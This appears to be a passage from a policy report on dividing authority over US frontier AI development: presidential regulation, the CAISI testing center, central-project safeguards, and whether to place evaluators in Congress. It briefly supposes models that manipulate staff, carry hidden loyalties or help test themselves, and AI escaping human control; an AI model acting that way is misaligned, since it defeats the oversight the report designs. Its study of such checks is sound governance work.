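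The president also acted first on frontier models. Trump signed the June order on testing two days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill (Haug Partners, *AI Regulation in Development*). The administration then restricted Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. They cite the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less open, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

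The legal basis is also uncertain. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that no existing law lets the president require approval before a model's release, and that Congress didn't write its emergency statutes for that purpose. A voluntary arrangement avoids the question because a company that agrees to wait has nothing to challenge in court.

Deadlock explains only part of this, because the administration had its own reasons to keep Congress from regulating. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* reports that the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier development and not to replace state rules with federal ones. A president who prefers no statute and can act alone has little reason to help break a deadlock. Earlier Congresses also contributed by passing broad laws, such as those on export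 controls, that a later president could apply to AI.

Congress could respond to deadlock by deciding in advance what happens when officials fail to agree. Removing checks would be the wrong response, since it would write into law the power that the president now gains from deadlock. Kornbluh instead proposes deadlines for a new AI agency, with default rules that take effect automatically if it misses them, an approach Congress once used for hazardous waste. An agency under pressure from a president or an industry could then no longer block a rule by doing nothing. Congress would still have to pass the law that sets these defaults, which may be easiest before either party knows whose president will be in office when they apply.

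## Designs for dividing authority inside and around an AI project

A law that sets defaults for an AI agency also has to specify who trains the model, tests it, decides whether to release it, decides who may use it, and has the power to stop it. Somebody else must appoint and pay those people. Some proposals would bring all frontier training into one project and divide authority within it, while others would leave training with companies and divide authority around them.

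### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares merging the Western developers into one project with keeping several separate projects. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might slow that race without a merger, and teams inside the merged project could still compete.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, and with a longer lead the United States could pause later without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A central project would also bring more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. If politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, its leaders would find it harder to stop when they most needed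 to.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and the government's help in securing them, but it would attract more determined thieves, and sooner. Forethought expects centralizing to protect more reliably against weaker thieves than against China, which has more resources than most and a stronger motive.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the skill and the incentive to expose the project's misconduct, and no competitor would push it to sell its best models. A president could also work far more closely with one project than with five. Internal checks and rules about selling access could make up for some of this, but Forethought points out that they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to one that doesn't, while a central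 project would share its models only as long as its managers chose to or the law required it.

The need to survive competition checks a company's behavior mainly where customers notice it, and the check weakens as one company pulls ahead. A government could keep the leader's rivals competitive by making it sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one, but that would also depend on policy.

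Forethought finds the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Much depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI escaping human control by a quarter but raise the risk of a small group seizing power from 3% to 6%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing control would otherwise be above 12%. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 40% could accept all their claims about power and still favor a single project.

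Readers raised other objections. One thought the main benefit of centralizing was that it would slow AI down, as happened with nuclear fusion when research concentrated on one large design and progress stalled. Another thought fusion had been waiting for better magnets. The reply to the first reader was that bureaucracy slows a project indiscriminately and makes it less competent, including at safety. A different reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another concern was that a president could put someone with no interest in the dangers in charge of a central project.

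The reader who raised the security problem also thought the public could wait a few more years for the best AI. The reply was that the imbalance of power during those years could become permanent, even though the wait itself does little harm.

Perhaps the most practical response was that few people can influence whether a government centralizes AI, but many could influence how. Forethought also recommends working toward good versions of either arrangement.

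### Safeguards inside a central project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the American government has already taken over AGI development and proposes seven features to make the project safer. They cover reporting, pauses, a board, auditing, diplomacy, methods of verifying treaties, and limits on research done by AI.

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time the computing power used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk team, so no single manager could withhold a warning. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that delivers a message to all its recipients at once. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach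 the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Any worker who suspected an imminent danger could have a training run halted. The person who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. To extend the halt, the worker would have to justify it in writing, perhaps within an hour, and then get approval from more senior people. The board would have the final say.

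Congress would give the board binding authority over training at new scales and over the project's internal use of its models. Technical teams would have to show that each step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a pattern for appointments. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

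If one party held three seats on a five-member board that needed four votes to approve a step, it could not approve one alone. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the other two members. If the law required four-fifths of the members still serving, the remaining three could approve anything. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, the project would have to wait until the Senate confirmed replacements, which would give the president a reason not to fire anyone.

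The design places the fewest limits on how officials use a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, partly to stop the experts from becoming too powerful, and treats concentration of power as outside the paper's scope. A president could therefore use a model that works as intended and has passed every check to spy on opponents. The paper also suggests a special inspector general, who could demand records and report abuses to Congress. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

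### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt a central project's models and compete to sell access to them, so the project wouldn't have to sell its own products. A stricter version would limit the central body to initial training, tests for catastrophic risks, and the further training that this work requires. More than five companies would adapt the models, test them for particular uses and sell them.

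This would end the domestic race without creating a monopoly over sales. The trainer could not overcharge the public or spend its profits on lobbying. Some countries divide their electricity industry in a similar way, with one company running the grid and others selling the power.

The sellers could check each other much better than they could check the trainer. They would all build on the same model, so a hidden loyalty in it could reach every seller's customers. The trainer would also get each new model first and could use it for AI research, so its advantage might grow quickly. Someone outside the trainer would have to enforce the ban on other uses.

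A seller might fear that if it reports a fault, the trainer will supply it last with the next model. The law should therefore require the trainer to supply every seller on the same day and on the same terms, with enough access to examine the model as well as sell it.

### Companies with owners around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or several publicly traded companies develop AGI, and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, could block a dangerous product or halt development. But it would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

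The company could also keep data centers abroad to make seizure harder. Optionally, each country in a group could hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the American data centers a signed message. If enough countries, perhaps two-thirds, withheld their messages, the data centers would stop.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalization, which would shut out the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. But a shareholder's voting power may not match their stake. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes, and founders might hold the most powerful kind. If a company had 89 one-vote shares, 10 ten-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the owner of that last share would get 1% of the profits and 84% of the votes. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but the share structure doesn't guarantee this.

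Bostrom thinks the arrangement could prevent extreme concentrations of power because the company and the government would each have significant power, creating "a kind of dual veto". The Anthropic dispute suggests that the company's veto would be weak if the government could turn to a rival. If there were only one company, its veto would be stronger, but the government would be more tempted to seize the company, so the barriers to seizure would matter most in that case. But the same barriers would protect a company executive who was planning to take power.

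Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. Because AI may advance faster than regulators can write rules, he thinks effective oversight may require officials to work unusually closely with the company, either inside it or through regular meetings with its leaders. That would give the government better information, but people who work together so closely may start to protect each other, and a veto is a weak check if the two sides that hold it have made a private deal.

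### Private certifiers and a public tester

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed giving much of the oversight of AI developers to private bodies, which the government would license to set standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to join. In return, the law would protect certified developers from most lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations.

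Competing certifiers could try different methods and adapt faster than a single agency. But a developer that chooses its certifier can look for a lenient one, and a certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund and accept a licensed auditor chosen by lottery.

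OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would rely more on a public body. Congress would make the Commerce Department's testing center permanent, and the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. The center could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Assessors certified by the center would also periodically examine the largest developers, including the powerful models they use internally.

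OpenAI would be one of the companies being tested, and its plan leaves it with the final decision. Mandatory publication would still be an improvement.

The deadline would stop an administration from holding up a disfavored company's model indefinitely, which is a reasonable fear after this summer. But an administration that wanted to help a favored company could leave the center short of staff and let the deadline pass. It would be better if a late test automatically went to a certified outside assessor with a second deadline, so that an administration would gain less from delay in either case.

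| Design | Trains | Tests | Decides on release | Can stop a model | Chooses the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's central project | Government project | Project teams and a risk team | Board, for internal use | Any worker briefly, then the board; also the president | The project; president and Senate choose the board |
| One trainer, many sellers | One restricted body | Trainer for catastrophic risks, sellers for particular uses | Trainer to sellers, sellers to the public | Trainer, before it supplies the sellers | Trainer and sellers |
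| Bostrom's open investment | One or several companies | Company, under government standards | Company | Company or host government | Mostly the company |
| Ball's certifiers | Companies | Licensed private bodies | Companies | Companies | Companies choose among licensed bodies |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Companies | Federal center and certified assessors | Companies | Companies | Cabinet department for the center; companies for their annual auditors |

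### Deciding how people may use AI

These designs cover building and testing models in much more detail than using them. Bostrom mostly leaves the use of models to the company, its customers and ordinary law. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated models, but an agency could still misuse one that had passed evaluation.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) pay more attention to how AI is used. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, because those systems now make decisions that people and institutions used to make. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person. Their framework distinguishes economic, epistemic (control over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical power. For each kind, they ask which actor is gaining power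 and which is losing it.

Some proposed checks are local or temporary. A community could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. Others would apply everywhere. National rules could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum, and oversight bodies could demand evidence from the people who deploy it. Public computing power would give the state and citizens AI that companies didn't control.

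A ban on a particular use can stop an abuse that a safety test would miss, because the test covers only the model. But these suggestions are examples of checks, not a full plan. Someone still has to appoint and pay the members of an "independent" oversight body.

Calling AI an actor can also obscure who is responsible. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had canceled, and public anger at the treatment of disadvantaged schools forced the government to abandon the results. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot explain itself, apologize or promise to reform. It also has no office to lose, so Madison's method would not restrain it. Including AI systems when mapping who has power is useful as long as a named official or executive answers for what each system does.

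### The federal testing center

The center that OpenAI wanted to strengthen, now called CAISI, has lost two directors this year. One lasted only days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs its parent institute, has been acting head since.

Control has meanwhile moved toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

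A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. A tester close to the president can get a warning to the people who decide on releases. ABC News reports that some people also expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding. More funding would help, since the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

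Critics worry that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows this has happened, and ABC News's account of the new reporting lines relies on two anonymous former officials. But outsiders have little way to check, because the center stopped publishing its reports on particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

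The center's testers don't work for the companies that build the models. But the administration, which supervises the tests, has a conflict of interest because it also buys AI, promotes American AI companies and influences when they release their models. It could want a good result for a favored supplier, or a bad one for a company it is in a dispute with.

OpenAI proposes that the center's director report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet-level official. This would help the center get staff and classified data from other agencies but would not resolve the conflict, because Cabinet members also answer to the president.

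### Moving the evaluator: a worked example

In a central project, the government would have an even stronger interest in the test results, because it would be testing its own work. Suppose Congress puts all frontier training in one federal department. The department's secretary appoints the heads of both the project and the evaluation office, and sets both budgets.

Suppose Congress moves the evaluation office into the legislative branch. Leaders of both parties must agree on its director, who serves a single ten-year term, and Congress funds the office several years ahead. The office sends its findings to the president and to committee members of both parties at the same time.

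Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, this office could not give the department orders. But the law could forbid the department from using a model until 60 days after handing it over for testing. Because the 60 days would start at the handover, the department would have a reason to cooperate, and the evaluator could not block a model by refusing to report.

| Attempt at capture | Evaluator in the builder's department | Evaluator in the legislature |
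|---|---|---|
| A project manager hides a dangerous result from the secretary | Probably fails, if the secretary wants to know | Probably fails |
| The secretary buries the evaluator's report | Succeeds | Fails |
| The president orders a hidden loyalty in the model | Probably succeeds | Fails only if the evaluator finds it and Congress acts |
| The president's party tries to install a loyal evaluator | Succeeds through the secretary | Fails if the other party refuses |
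| A committee chair demands a favor for a clean report | Fails, because the chair doesn't control the evaluator | Could succeed |
| Officials secretly use a model they never handed over | Succeeds if the secretary is involved | Succeeds unless somebody reports it |

Moving the evaluator mainly prevents capture from above, but it also creates a new danger because members of Congress have their own interests. Requiring both parties to agree on the director reduces that danger but could leave the job empty, so a deputy from the permanent staff should fill in until they agree.

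The legislature's evaluator may also be worse at finding faults, because it works farther from the engineers. Suppose the department's evaluator notices 80% of dangerous faults, but there is a 10% chance that the secretary will suppress whatever it finds. A dangerous fault then has a 72% chance of reaching someone willing to act. If the legislature's evaluator notices only 70%, and there is a 5% chance that congressional leaders will suppress its findings, that chance is 66.5%.

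With these illustrative numbers, the department's evaluator does better on average. But when the secretary wants to suppress a finding, the department's evaluator never succeeds, while the legislature's still succeeds 66.5% of the time. A faction that planned to misuse the project would try to get its own person appointed as secretary, so the average is a poor guide to protection against capture. If the chance of a dishonest secretary is above about 17%, the legislature's evaluator does better on average too.

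Keeping both evaluators would be better than choosing one. If they work independently, at least one gets a warning through 91% of the time. The department's evaluator could advise engineers every day, while the legislature's would check the most important models. They would need to run some different tests, since both could miss the same problem if they relied on the same test.

After 60 days, the department could still use the model, however bad the report was, and the president could veto a bill to stop it. For the most dangerous uses, the law should instead require advance approval from Congress, as O'Keefe proposes.

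With a central project, neither evaluator would have an outside AI good enough to test the project's models. If an evaluator used the project's own AI, a model with a hidden loyalty might help test itself. Evaluators would need a capable model from somewhere else, such as a separate public program or a private developer left out of the merger. CAISSI could already use one company's model to help examine another's, but it would lose that option if the government merged all the developers.
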